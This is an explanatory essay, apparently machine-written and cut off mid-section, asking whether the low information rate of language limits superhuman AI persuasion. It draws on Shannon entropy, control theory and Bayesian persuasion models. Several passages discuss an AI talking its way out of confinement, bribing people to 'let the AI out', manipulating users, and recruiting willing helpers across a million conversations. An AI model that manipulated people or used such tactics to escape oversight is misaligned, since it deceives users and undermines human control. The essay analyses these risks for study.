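# Does the low bandwidth of natural language protect humans from superhuman persuasion?

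## The bandwidth argument and the terms it uses

The bandwidth argument is the claim that even a very intelligent AI could not control people through human language, because language is too narrow a channel. It comes from a debate about "superpersuasion", the idea that an AI far cleverer than any human could talk people into whatever it wanted. An AI that can only talk would not need a body, a bank account or access to other computers if it could reliably get people to act on its behalf. If it could not, confining a dangerous system to a text window would offer real protection.

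Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry, measured in bits per second. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, such as the two sides of a coin. Ten bits are enough to choose among 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, options. Speech carries tens of bits per second, while a home internet connection carries tens of millions or more.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. This broad definition includes a doctor explaining a trial result, and also a bribe or a blackmail threat, since these too change what a person does through words. It excludes drugging someone. People sometimes submit to persuasion willingly, and El-Sayed and Brown (2024) point to the demand for it in educational coaching and weight management. Manipulation is a narrower term, though its boundaries are blurry. It means influence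 that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. *Persuasion*, a set of online research notes last updated in 2025, treats non-rational persuasion as an unclear concept that probably excludes lies, perhaps because someone who believes a lie may be reasoning well from a false premise. Lies still count as manipulation here because they work by deceiving.

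### The premises

People usually put the bandwidth argument in a sentence or two. Laid out in full, it runs like this:

1. Language carries few bits per second.
2. Controlling a person's mind would take many bits, far more than a conversation delivers.
3. People also resist what others tell them, so much of what gets through changes nothing.
4. Greater intelligence helps an AI choose better words, but it neither widens the channel nor removes the resistance.
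5. Therefore intelligence alone cannot buy unlimited influence through words.

Few people would dispute that language is slow, but the claim that control needs many bits is harder to assess because it depends on what control involves. An online essay that ranks possible levels of superpersuasion gives the fullest informal version of the argument. It argues that to steer a brain precisely, an AI would have to get enough data out of the person to model that brain, then put enough data back in to move it where it wanted, all through a channel that is narrow in both directions. The essay compares this to attacking a computer through its screen and keyboard. Two machines can show the same pixels while one runs Linux and the other Windows, and an attack that works on one will generally fail on the other. An attacker who sees only the surface is limited to surface-level attacks. Against a human,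 that means offering a million pounds to let the AI out, rather than using a secret string of words that makes the listener obey.

This is a good argument about control in the literal sense, where the AI picks any action and the person performs it, but a much weaker one about ordinary influence. A nod from a trusted adviser carries about one bit, yet it can determine whether someone signs a contract, because everything else that goes into the decision comes from that person's own mind.

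The case for resistance rests partly on evolution. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an online essay that predates the current generation of chatbots, argues that our ancestors probably gained from manipulating others and from avoiding manipulation, so natural selection should have left few easy ways to manipulate people. The essay applies this argument to short interactions with parties the listener has no reason to trust, but not to a companion or assistant that someone talks to every day for months. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier also supports the premise, arguing in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global problems, that we seriously underrate the judgement of ordinary people. 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* includes a segment on why Mercier expects even a superhuman AI to be less persuasive than many fear.

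Resistance and low bandwidth are separate obstacles to persuasion, though people often confuse them. An AI can make up for a slow channel by talking for longer, since a month of conversation carries far more bits than a minute. But extra time alone won't persuade someone who has decided not to listen. The AI needs that person's trust, and a speaker the listener trusts may need very few words.

### Ten words, and half a chess set

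The economist Bryan Caplan gave the best-known statement of the argument in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said he was very confident that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not construct ten words that would make him kill himself, adding that "words don't work that way."

If an AI picks each word from a vocabulary of 50,000, it can produce about 10<sup>47</sup> different ten-word strings, which is roughly 156 bits of choice. Most of these strings are gibberish. Unlimited intelligence would at most let the AI find the most persuasive string, which would not help if none of them worked.

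So the disagreement is about what the list contains, and people's intuitions about that differ widely. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the poster trevor1 claimed that some combination of roughly 50 to 200 words would convince more than 30% of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important, and that a superintelligence could generate it. Changing a view about wild animals is a much smaller effect than suicide, and 200 words is many more than ten, so Caplan and trevor1 could both be right, though neither offers an experiment.

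Caplan had given a more careful version a year earlier, also on 80,000 Hours, while discussing a bet against the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether AI will have wiped humans from the surface of the Earth by 2030. That version set the limit at ten seconds rather than ten words. Caplan treated the time needed to talk him into killing himself as a function of the persuader's intelligence. If T(I) is the shortest time a persuader of intelligence I would need, the claim is that T(I) stays above ten seconds however large I becomes. Caplan added that perhaps no amount of time would be enough.

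If persuasion takes at least ten seconds, or even ten hours, an AI could still succeed over a year of daily conversation. People are protected from a patient persuader only if the stronger claim, that T(I) is infinite, is true, and Caplan put that claim forward as a "maybe".

The essay on levels of superpersuasion, which quotes Caplan's ten words with approval, compares persuasion to chess. A far superhuman chess program that has only half its pieces will lose to a mediocre human. Similarly, the essay suggests, an AI that can say only 500 words would struggle to convince a mediocre human to kill his grandmother, though it could get much further with legs and a gun. The comparison is useful because it shows how a shortage of means can cancel an advantage in skill, but it doesn't establish how severe the shortage is. A strong chess program can give up a knight and still beat most club players,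 so we still need to settle whether speaking only in words is like losing a knight or like losing half the pieces.

### How far persuasion might go

"Superhuman persuasion" means persuasion stronger than the best human persuaders achieve. It ranges from slightly outperforming a professional canvasser to totally controlling another person's body. The same essay divides this range into levels.

| Level | What the persuader can do | A reason for doubt |
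|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuades less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman | None: the author thinks AI has already got this far |
| 2. Ordinary human | Persuades about as well as the best car salesman at the local dealership | Human persuaders trade favours, and an AI has no money, status or romance to offer |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Gives people entirely new goals, such as devoting their lives to a cause | Famous leaders may owe more to their circumstances than to their skill |
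| 4a. Charismatic leader, multiplied | Does this to many people at once and tailors the appeal to each | Beyond about 100 types of listener, further tailoring may add little |
| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Gets people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | Hypnosis seems to need a suggestible person who is ready for it |
| 5. Arbitrary behavioural control | Makes a person do anything the body is capable of | The brain may be too chaotic to steer, too costly to simulate or too hard to reach through words |

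The author would be surprised if anything above level 4a were possible, and very surprised by level 5. The argument for level 5 is that if a person is capable of an action, some brain state must produce it, and an AI could cause the action by working out that state and bringing it about. Experimenters have triggered seizures in rats by activating specific neurons. But they did so by inserting proteins that make neurons sensitive to light and shining light on the exposed brain, which is far more direct than conversation. A seizure is also a crude breakdown of function, and much easier to cause than a walk across the room to pick up a particular object.

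A better precedent, to my mind the only one that should worry a defender of the bandwidth argument, comes from AI systems themselves.

Someone who knows the internal parameters of a neural network can construct innocent-looking inputs that force a chosen output. If brains work similarly, some sequence of words or sounds might do the same to a person. But nobody knows a brain's parameters, so an AI would have to find the sequence without them and then deliver it in a normal conversation.

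Current systems fall in an awkward gap near the bottom of the scale. They are more persuasive than a car salesman but far from able to get people to devote their lives to a cause. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes a study of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans in text. The models moved opinions on policy about five points further than elite debaters and professional canvassers did, which is superhuman persuasion by a small margin.

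In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post that Tadepalli (2026) reproduces in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. His prediction is about the order in which abilities arrive and doesn't specify how large the advantage would be. Elon Musk made a more dramatic prediction in October 2026, that many people will get "one-shotted" by super-persuasive superintelligences and that he might be one of them. Tadepalli doubts that even the small advantage found in experiments carries over to ordinary life, where people can ignore the machine.

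### Control and harm

Whether words could give an AI arbitrary control over people is a different question from whether they could give it enough influence to do serious harm, and an answer to one does not settle the other.

Caplan's point about the ten words applies only to arbitrary control, as the rest of the 2023 interview shows. The host, Rob Wiblin, agreed with it and then raised a different worry, from the researcher Holden Karnofsky, that AIs no more capable than smart humans could still overwhelm people by numbers, because software copies itself much faster than people reproduce. That did not worry Caplan either, but for reasons unrelated to language. He expects humans to build machines that serve human ends and to keep a way of switching them off.

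People who worry about harmful AI influence think a modest advantage over human persuaders may be enough. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that dictators have taken over countries with merely human powers of persuasion, so an AI could help many ambitious people, then give more help to those who make progress, without completely controlling any of them. Even if only one person in 10,000 agreed to do something dangerous, a million conversations would yield 100 helpers. *Risks from AI persuasion* adds that human persuaders have limited time for each person, while an AI companion or assistant would not, so AI could shift opinion a great deal without being superhuman at persuasion. A commenter on the first essay asks why anyone should assume the AI is limited to words, when AI systems already generate images, video and sound.

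### How an experiment measures persuasion

Most of the evidence on either question comes from experiments that share a basic design. Suppose 1,000 people take part. A computer randomly picks 500 of them to chat for ten minutes with a language model that argues for a tax on sugar. The other 500, the control group, chat with the same model about cooking. Everyone then rates their support for the tax from 0 to 100. The first group averages 56 and the control group 50, so the effect is 6 percentage points (pp).

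Random assignment lets the experimenters attribute the difference to the conversation. If people had picked their own topic, those who already liked the tax might have chosen to talk about it. The control group also accounts for anything else that might have shifted opinion that day, such as a news story about diabetes.

A percentage-point effect can also describe actions. If 12% of the control group and 15% of the persuaded group sign a petition, the effect is a 3 pp increase in the share who sign. This differs from a 3-point increase on a scale of support, and it may well matter more.

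Whether 6 points is a large effect depends on how much people's opinions already differed, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If ratings of the sugar tax have an SD of 30 points, the effect is 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 SD. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move an average person from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. On an issue where people mostly agree and the SD is only 10 points, the same 6 points would be 0.6 SD.

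The size of the experiment also matters. With 500 people in each group and an SD of 30, chance will usually produce a gap of less than 4 points, so a gap of 6 is probably real, but an effect of 1 or 2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. This is one reason to run very large studies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants.

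Even a very large study of this kind has limits. People answer straight after the conversation, and *Risks from AI persuasion* cautions that their answers may differ from what they really believe or will later do. The average also doesn't show how many people changed their views. An effect of 6 percentage points could mean that everyone shifted by 6 points, or that nine people in ten did not change while the tenth shifted by 60. The difference hardly matters when the issue is a sugar tax, but it matters enormously if an AI is looking for a few devoted helpers.

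## Information theory: what a slow channel can and cannot limit

The slowness of language is the only premise of the bandwidth argument that researchers have measured directly. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated how much information English carries in 1951, and psychologists and linguists have since timed speech, reading and many other activities. Most of their figures fall between about 10 and 40 bits per second, and much of the spread comes from differences in what they counted as information.

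### How many bits are in a sentence

A letter carries no information if a reader can predict it with certainty, and one bit if it is equally likely to be either of two letters. The entropy of a language is the average number of bits each letter carries for a reader who uses all the preceding text to predict the next letter.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon estimated how much information each character of English text carries by having people guess a passage one character at a time until they got each one right. In one passage of 102 characters, the guesser got 79 right on the first try. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry about 4.8 bits. For people who could see roughly the previous 100 characters, Shannon estimated that each character carried between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, or about one bit.

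Developers train language models to play the same game, predicting the next piece of text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a result consistent with Shannon's from running 925 Reddit stories through a model. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that the estimate keeps falling slowly as the model is given more of a text, out to about 10,000 characters. One bit is therefore, if anything, a little high for someone who has already read much of a long document.

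AI prose also does not seem to carry more information per character than human prose. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.77 bits per character for the prose in a library of old books and 0.74 for long-form prose by OpenAI's GPT-5. Neither sample was written to persuade, but the comparison fits the premise that intelligence does not increase the bandwidth of language.

Speech gives a higher number, an average of 39 bits per second across 17 languages. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) recorded 170 people reading 15 short texts aloud, each person in one of these languages. They multiplied syllables per second by the information per syllable, which they estimated from large collections of writing. A syllable carries 4.8 bits in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese, but people speak the denser languages more slowly, so all 17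 languages are fairly close to the average.

Coupé and colleagues' figure of 39 bits per second is three times what Shannon's estimate of one bit per character implies. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, apply Shannon's estimate to a comfortable narration speed of 160 words a minute, with five characters to a word, and get 13 bits per second. The methods differ mainly in how much context they use to predict what comes next. Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable using only the previous syllable of the same word. Real listeners also know how sentences usually go, so 13 is the better estimate of how much is new to them, and 39 is a generous ceiling.

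For text, the reader's speed matters most. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At one bit per character, that average is about 20 bits per second. Zheng and Meister list reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, but at one bit per character that would require 336 to 540 words a minute, faster than most adults read.

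### Ten bits per second

The best-known figure from Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, is lower still. They argue that human behaviour of almost any kind runs at about 10 bits per second. They calculate a rate by working out how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time and converting that number to bits.

An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 bits per second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the champion took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. The record holder at memorising binary digits managed 4.9 bits per second over five minutes, and a card champion who memorised a shuffled deck in under 13 seconds reached 17.7.

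The figure includes only differences that matter to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains in a discussion of brain implants, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, while pressing the same key slightly harder does not. This makes the figure awkward to apply to persuasion. A tremor in the voice is noise when someone reads out a phone number, but it might decide whether a listener believes an apology. Zheng and Meister concede that the rate would be hard even to define for activities such as dancing, which have no correct answer, and the same may be true of persuasion.

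Far more information enters through the eyes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the 6 million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and that the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity, gives a much lower figure of 1 million bits per second leaving the eye. By its estimate, only about 10,000 of those reach the input area of the visual cortex, but that is still 500 times the reading rate.

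If Zheng and Meister are right that a viewer never extracts more than about 10 bits per second, an AI would gain almost no usable bandwidth by using video, even though high-definition video takes about 5 million bits per second, according to The New York Times (2024). Video may still make the AI more persuasive, since recognising a trusted face takes very few bits.

### Fourteen minutes of text

Suppose someone chats with an AI by text for 14 minutes (840 seconds). At 10 bits per second, the person can take in at most 8,400 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of messages the AI can choose between, so 8,400 bits allow 2<sup>8,400</sup> different messages.

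In *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin estimates the size of such numbers by counting every ten bits as about three decimal digits, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. By that rule 2<sup>8,400</sup> has about 2,520 digits, and the exact count is 2,529. The other rates give larger totals.

| Rate | Bits per second | Bits in 14 minutes | Distinct messages |
|---|---|---|---|
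| Human behaviour | 10 | 8,400 | about 10<sup>2,529</sup> |
| Listening to English | 13 | 10,920 | about 10<sup>3,287</sup> |
| Reading 238 words a minute, at one bit per character | about 20 | 16,660 | about 10<sup>5,015</sup> |
| Speech across 17 languages | 39 | 32,760 | about 10<sup>9,862</sup> |

These are upper limits, since in a real conversation the person also has to think and reply. An AI can write much faster than anyone reads, so the exchange is limited by the person's reading speed. Finding out whether slowing the AI to human writing speed makes it less persuasive requires an experiment.

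The totals are between one and about four kilobytes, less than most photographs on a phone, but even that little data allows an enormous number of different messages. At 10 bits per second, a sender can choose among more messages after 27 seconds than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10<sup>80</sup>). So a shortage of different things to say isn't what stops an AI from talking someone into something in 14 minutes.

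### Selecting an outcome and causing a large one

The cap does limit how many outcomes a sender can reliably choose among. With three bits, an AI can choose among eight outcomes but not nine, however intelligent it is. For this reason, safety researchers have proposed restricting a powerful AI to a short list of possible answers.

The cap does not limit the effect of the message the sender chooses. A head of state's yes or no to a general's request to attack carries one bit, like the trusted adviser's nod, and the yes may start a war that kills millions. In some economic models of persuasion, the sender's best possible message carries a single bit.

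Small amounts of information can also change the brain's wiring. Zheng and Meister discuss experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Kittens normally see edges at every angle across 180 degrees, but these saw a range of only about 40. Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens could have learned at most log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about two bits, from this, yet it changed some of the wiring in their brains. However, the kittens received the same two bits over and over, unlike someone who reads a ten-word message.

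The bandwidth argument also assumes that controlling a person takes more bits than a conversation delivers. The 10-bit figure casts doubt on this assumption. If everything a person does amounts to about 10 bits per second, then specifying all of it also takes about 10 bits per second, which speech can carry. In dictation, for example, the speaker chooses every word the typist types. Zheng and Meister make a related point about Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would serve just as well.

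But a typist taking dictation has agreed to type. To make someone type against their will by directly controlling their brain state, an AI would have to specify what an enormous number of neurons do. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the behaviour of the whole person. A reader taking in 20 bits per second therefore receives only as much information as two neurons transmit, and the brain has about 100 billion neurons.

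Most of what people fear from a persuasive AI lies between steering neurons and dictating to a willing typist, because the AI must first persuade the person to cooperate. We can't measure how hard that is by counting bits.

### What the AI needs to know about its target

Choosing among 2<sup>8,400</sup> messages is useful only if the AI can tell which one will work. Two results from control theory help make this precise.

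The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns a controller trying to keep some outcome steady while the world disturbs it. If each disturbance calls for a different response, the controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. The Cybernetics Society quotes Ashby's own summary, "only variety can destroy variety." Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it as a formula:

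V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V stands for variety, which we can measure in bits. V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and K is the variety the system absorbs by itself. V(E) is the variety left in the outcome, which is zero under perfect control.

A chatbot that tries to stop customers from cancelling a subscription might have four stock replies (2 bits) for 16 equally common reasons for leaving (4 bits). If each reason needs its own reply, and nothing else keeps customers from leaving, at least 2 bits of variety remain in the outcomes, so the chatbot can't bring every conversation to the same end. In practice, one offer, such as a free month, might deal with most of the 16 reasons. An AI that composes its own replies has thousands of bits of variety available, so it can easily meet Ashby's condition, but it still has to find out each customer's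 reason for leaving.

The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd put a number on that problem. In their terms, a controller works by reducing uncertainty about where a system will end up. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare a controller that acts blindly with one that first observes the system, and prove that

ΔH<sub>closed</sub> ≤ ΔH<sub>open</sub> + I(X;C)

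Here ΔH<sub>open</sub> is the largest reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that a controller can achieve without observing the system. ΔH<sub>closed</sub> is the largest reduction it can achieve when it observes the system first, and I(X;C) is the number of bits it learns by observing. Each bit the controller learns lets it reduce uncertainty by at most one more bit.

Their example is a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, with a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. A controller that can't observe the state achieves nothing, because the state is as uncertain after a flip as before. A controller that observes the state first learns one bit, flips only when it sees a 0, and always ends up with a 1. A human version is a voter who is equally likely to be for or against a sugar tax, and a persuader whose only tool is an argument that reverses whatever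 view the voter holds. The argument doesn't help the persuader until the voter reveals which side they are on.

If the persuader has a trick that gets both kinds of voter to support the tax, such as a large enough bribe, the persuader no longer needs to know anything about the voter. Touchette and Lloyd's account allows for this, since a controller needs no information to use an action that drives many starting states into the same end state. So their bound allows a powerful message that works on nearly everyone. It limits only the extra control gained from knowing about a person, which cannot exceed the amount known.

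The bandwidth argument therefore also applies to the channel from the person to the AI. If someone spends half of the 14 minutes typing at the advanced typist's rate of 10 bits per second, the AI receives at most 4,200 bits, and many of those will be about the sugar tax rather than the person. By contrast, Zheng and Meister estimate that everything a human brain could get from its genes and a lifetime of experience amounts to about 5 gigabytes, or 40 billion bits. A more intelligent AI can extract more of the information in each reply, up to the total the reply contains.

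Before the conversation starts, though, the AI has learned a lot about people in general from a vast amount of human writing, which helps it choose what to say first to a stranger. It may also have learned about this person from old chats or a social media profile, and that information counts the same as any other in the bound. Researchers have measured how much such knowledge helps in experiments that tailor messages to the listener.

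Touchette and Lloyd also apply their result to chaos, where tiny differences grow until they make prediction impossible. In a simple chaotic system where uncertainty doubles at every step, a controller that can only nudge the system must gather at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. One could therefore measure, in principle, whether a brain is too chaotic to steer. If uncertainty about a person's momentary brain state grows by more than 10 bits per second, an AI that sees only typed replies cannot keep up, however intelligent it is. Nobody knows the rate for a human brain.

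Touchette and Lloyd's theory also doesn't cover controllers that remember, learn and adapt, as chatbots do. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compares its results to those for a channel without memory and leaves such controllers to future work.

### Shared knowledge, long acquaintance and large audiences

One objection to the bandwidth argument is that a short message can point to knowledge the listener already has. In the game of Twenty Questions, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of about a million things. Having more in common with the receiver also lets the sender spell out less. Shannon illustrated this with imaginary identical twins. In one of his guessing experiments, a person guessed 89 of the 129 characters in a passage correctly on the first try. If each of those characters were replaced with a dash, a twin who thinks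 in exactly the same way could rebuild the whole passage from the dashes and the 40 remaining letters.

A message containing few bits can still have a large effect. The four words "Do what we agreed" can set off a month of work, but only if the listener has already agreed to something and the speaker knows about it. Similarly, an AI can remind a man of his late father in a few words if it knows that the father has died and what he was like. To give someone an entirely new cause to live for, it would also have to convey the cause itself, which takes longer.

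Half an hour of conversation a day adds up to 182.5 hours in a year, or about 6.6 million bits at 10 bits per second, nearly 800 times the total for the 14-minute conversation. If the person spends half that time typing, the AI could receive up to 3 million bits. That is plenty to learn what someone fears, whom they trust and when they are lonely, since these things change slowly. It helps much less with anything that changes from moment to moment, because what the AI learned last month is out of date.

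So the bandwidth argument doesn't establish a general limit on persuasion over long relationships, though an AI still competes with other influences. Half an hour a day with an AI is about 3% of a person's 16 waking hours, and family, colleagues and the news take up some of the rest. An AI that became someone's main companion would face less competition.

An AI talking to a million people at once sends out about 10 million bits per second in total, enough for two high-definition video streams. Each person still takes in only 10 bits per second, so adding listeners doesn't change the limit on what the AI can do to any one of them.

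An AI that can talk to many people doesn't need to persuade any particular one. Picking out the one willing helper in 10,000 takes about 13 bits, since 2<sup>13</sup> is 8,192, but the AI doesn't have to send those bits to anyone. It can ask everyone the same question and wait for someone to say yes. It can also try different openings on different people and keep the ones that work, which gives it a better opening for the next stranger before it knows anything about them. This is little help if the plan depends on one particular engineer opening one particular door, because that engineer may well say no.

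## Economic and computational models of persuasion

Economists have worked out how far a persuader can move a listener who reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the standard model, in which the persuader sometimes has no use for more than one bit. The listener starts with a prior, the probability she assigns to a claim, and uses Bayes' rule to revise it according to how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

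### The prosecutor and the judge

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor cannot lie or hide results, but he can choose how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The judge knows what he chose and why.

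With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, because 30% is less than 50%. With a perfect investigation she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that errs in his favour. It reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the sums are:

1. 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent.
2. All 30 guilty defendants get a "guilty" report.
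3. So do 3/7 of the 70 innocent defendants, which is another 30.
4. Of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" report, half are guilty, so the judge is exactly 50% sure and convicts all 60.
5. The other 40 get an "innocent" report. All of them are innocent, and the judge acquits them.

The judge is right to convict given her threshold, even though she knows that half the people she convicts are innocent. Her beliefs average out to her prior, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. This holds for any evidence a Bayesian might see, so a persuader can change only how her beliefs are spread around that average. The prosecutor gains only because her decision is all or nothing. A belief of 50% gets him a conviction as surely as 100% would, and he loses nothing when her belief falls to 0%, because she would have acquitted at 30% anyway.

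### Why more bandwidth adds nothing

Suppose the prosecutor writes a 300-page report instead. The judge can still only convict or acquit, so we can replace every possible report that would make her convict with the word "convict" and every other report with "acquit". If she sees "convict", she knows that the full report would have left her at least 50% sure of guilt. An average of probabilities that are all at least 50% is also at least 50%, so she still convicts.

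Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a persuader never needs more distinct messages than the listener has actions to choose from. At Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second, the prosecutor's one-bit message takes a tenth of a second.

The prosecutor's report also gives the judge very little information. When the prior probability of guilt is 30%, learning for certain whether the defendant is guilty provides 0.88 bits of Shannon information, but the report provides only 0.28. If the prosecutor told the judge everything, he would win half as many convictions.

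### The limit that does exist

The prosecutor cannot get above 60%, however clever he is. Call the prior p, the judge's threshold T and the share of defendants she convicts q. At least a fraction T of the people she convicts must be guilty, so at least qT of all defendants are both guilty and convicted. That cannot exceed p, the share who are guilty at all. So

q ≤ p ÷ T

and here 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Neither the persuader's intelligence nor the length of the conversation appears in the formula.

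Now suppose only 1% of defendants are guilty. Out of 1,000 defendants, 10 are guilty, and the prosecutor can group at most 10 innocent defendants with them without pushing the judge's belief that each one is guilty below 50%. She convicts all 20, or 2% of defendants. If she insisted on being 95% sure, he could get at most 1.05% of defendants convicted.

This gives Caplan a better argument than bandwidth does. Suppose a man thinks there is a one in a million chance that killing himself would be right, and would do it only if he were at least 90% sure. The chance that a persuader could get him to do it is at most 1.1 in a million, even with years to talk. But by the same formula, people have little protection against everyday requests. An employee who thinks a message from the IT department is 40% likely to be genuine, and who clicks if that likelihood reaches 50%, can be persuaded to click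 up to 80% of the time.

### When there are too few messages

Bandwidth matters if the persuader has fewer different messages to choose from than the listener has actions. Imagine a shop with four products, each equally likely to be the one that suits a customer. The customer buys a product only if at least 80% sure it is the right one. The shop wants to make a sale and doesn't care which product it sells.

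Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, solve problems of this kind. With two possible messages, the shop can recommend one product and must otherwise say it has no recommendation, so it makes a sale 31% of the time (0.25 ÷ 0.8). With three messages, it can recommend two products and makes a sale 62.5% of the time. With four, it can always name the right product and always makes a sale, so a fifth message would not increase sales.

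Aybas and Turkel also prove a limit on how much each extra message can raise the persuader's payoff. If the persuader's worst outcome counts as zero, going from k messages to k + 1 raises the payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) of its current value. At most, the third message can therefore triple the payoff and the 102nd can add 2%.

Those small gains can still add up. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang, 2016) studies a go-between who knows what a buyer would pay and can send the seller one of M messages about it. If the buyer's value could be any of n amounts, the seller may earn only about M/n of what they would earn with full information. With 1,000 amounts and 10 messages, that is roughly 1%. But the loss depends heavily on the go-between's aim. A go-between who wants to maximise the combined benefit to buyer and seller can get close to the best possible result with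 a number of messages that grows only with the logarithm of n.

These losses are large, but they occur in very small channels. Choosing among 1,000 messages takes only ten bits, and even a short chat can carry thousands of bits, far more than is needed to influence whether someone votes, buys something or opens a door.

A persuader can also make up for a narrow channel by combining several decisions in one message. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) describes a firm with many projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. Investors approve a project if they are at least 7/8 sure that it is good. With one yes-or-no message per project, the firm wins approval for 4/7 (57%) of them, which is again the prior divided by the threshold.

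Suppose the firm can send only half as many messages. If it reports on only half its projects, approvals fall to 29%. If it pairs the projects and sends one verdict per pair, it gets 33%. With a very large number of projects and a single code that covers them all jointly, it can get close to 52%. In that case, halving the bandwidth lowers approvals by only about five percentage points, but investors must be able to follow an elaborate code.

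### Supplying the interpretation

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge already knows what each piece of evidence means, but people often rely on doctors, lawyers and financial advisers to interpret evidence for them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) therefore studies a persuader who adds no facts and only interprets the ones the listener has. The listener adopts the persuader's interpretation if those facts are more likely under it than under the listener's own.

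In their example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who starts with no idea of the entrepreneur's chance of success, and assumes it was the same for all five companies, puts the sixth company's chance at 57%. A persuader then suggests that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. If the investor accepts this, the estimate rises to 80%.

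This exact run of results has a probability of 1.7% under the investor's theory and 8.3% under the persuader's, so the investor switches, even though the original theory is true in this example. If the investor were willing to consider any interpretation, the persuader could push the estimate to 99%. The persuader's theory, "She learned from her mistakes," is only five words long, so a slow channel does not prevent this kind of persuasion.

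There is still a limit. By Bayes's rule, belief in a claim after seeing the facts equals

prior × (probability of the facts if the claim is true) ÷ (overall probability of the facts).

The probability of the facts if the belief is true can't exceed 1, and the listener would reject a new interpretation that made the facts less probable overall than their own interpretation did. So, by Bayes' rule, a persuader can never raise the belief above the prior divided by the probability that the listener's own interpretation gave to the facts.

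Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply this to a broker selling an investment fund that had high returns last year. The investor thinks 20% of funds are good, and that good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad ones 25%. High returns therefore have a probability of 35%, and seeing them makes the investor 43% sure that the fund is good. The investor will buy only if at least 50% sure. The broker can raise the investor's confidence to 57% (20 ÷ 35) by arguing that good funds always have high returns and bad ones seldom do. If the investor had thought that only 10% of funds were good, the broker could have raised it to 33% at most.

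Unlike the prosecutor, the broker sees the facts before choosing what to say. If returns had been poor, he could have blamed a bad year for the market. He can therefore shift the investor's beliefs in his favour on average, which nobody can do to the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

A persuader can most easily change how a listener interprets facts when the facts are surprising, because a listener who can't explain something is open to other explanations. The same is true when there are many facts that could mean several things. For example, someone who tells a chatbot about their marriage every evening for a year gives it many such facts to reinterpret.

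Competition limits this power, but it doesn't reliably lead people to the truth. When prosecution and defence each offer a jury the interpretation that suits them, the jurors tend to accept the one that makes the evidence look unsurprising. If all the evidence is open to any interpretation, they decide as they would have without it. An AI talking to someone in private has no rival, and it can give different people different interpretations. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that private, tailored messages work better than one public message when listeners differ.

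The listeners in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model are unrealistically passive in some ways. They can compare interpretations but never think of one themselves, and they don't discount what a biased speaker tells them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that biased speakers can still mislead listeners who are more sceptical of them.

### How hard it is to find the right message

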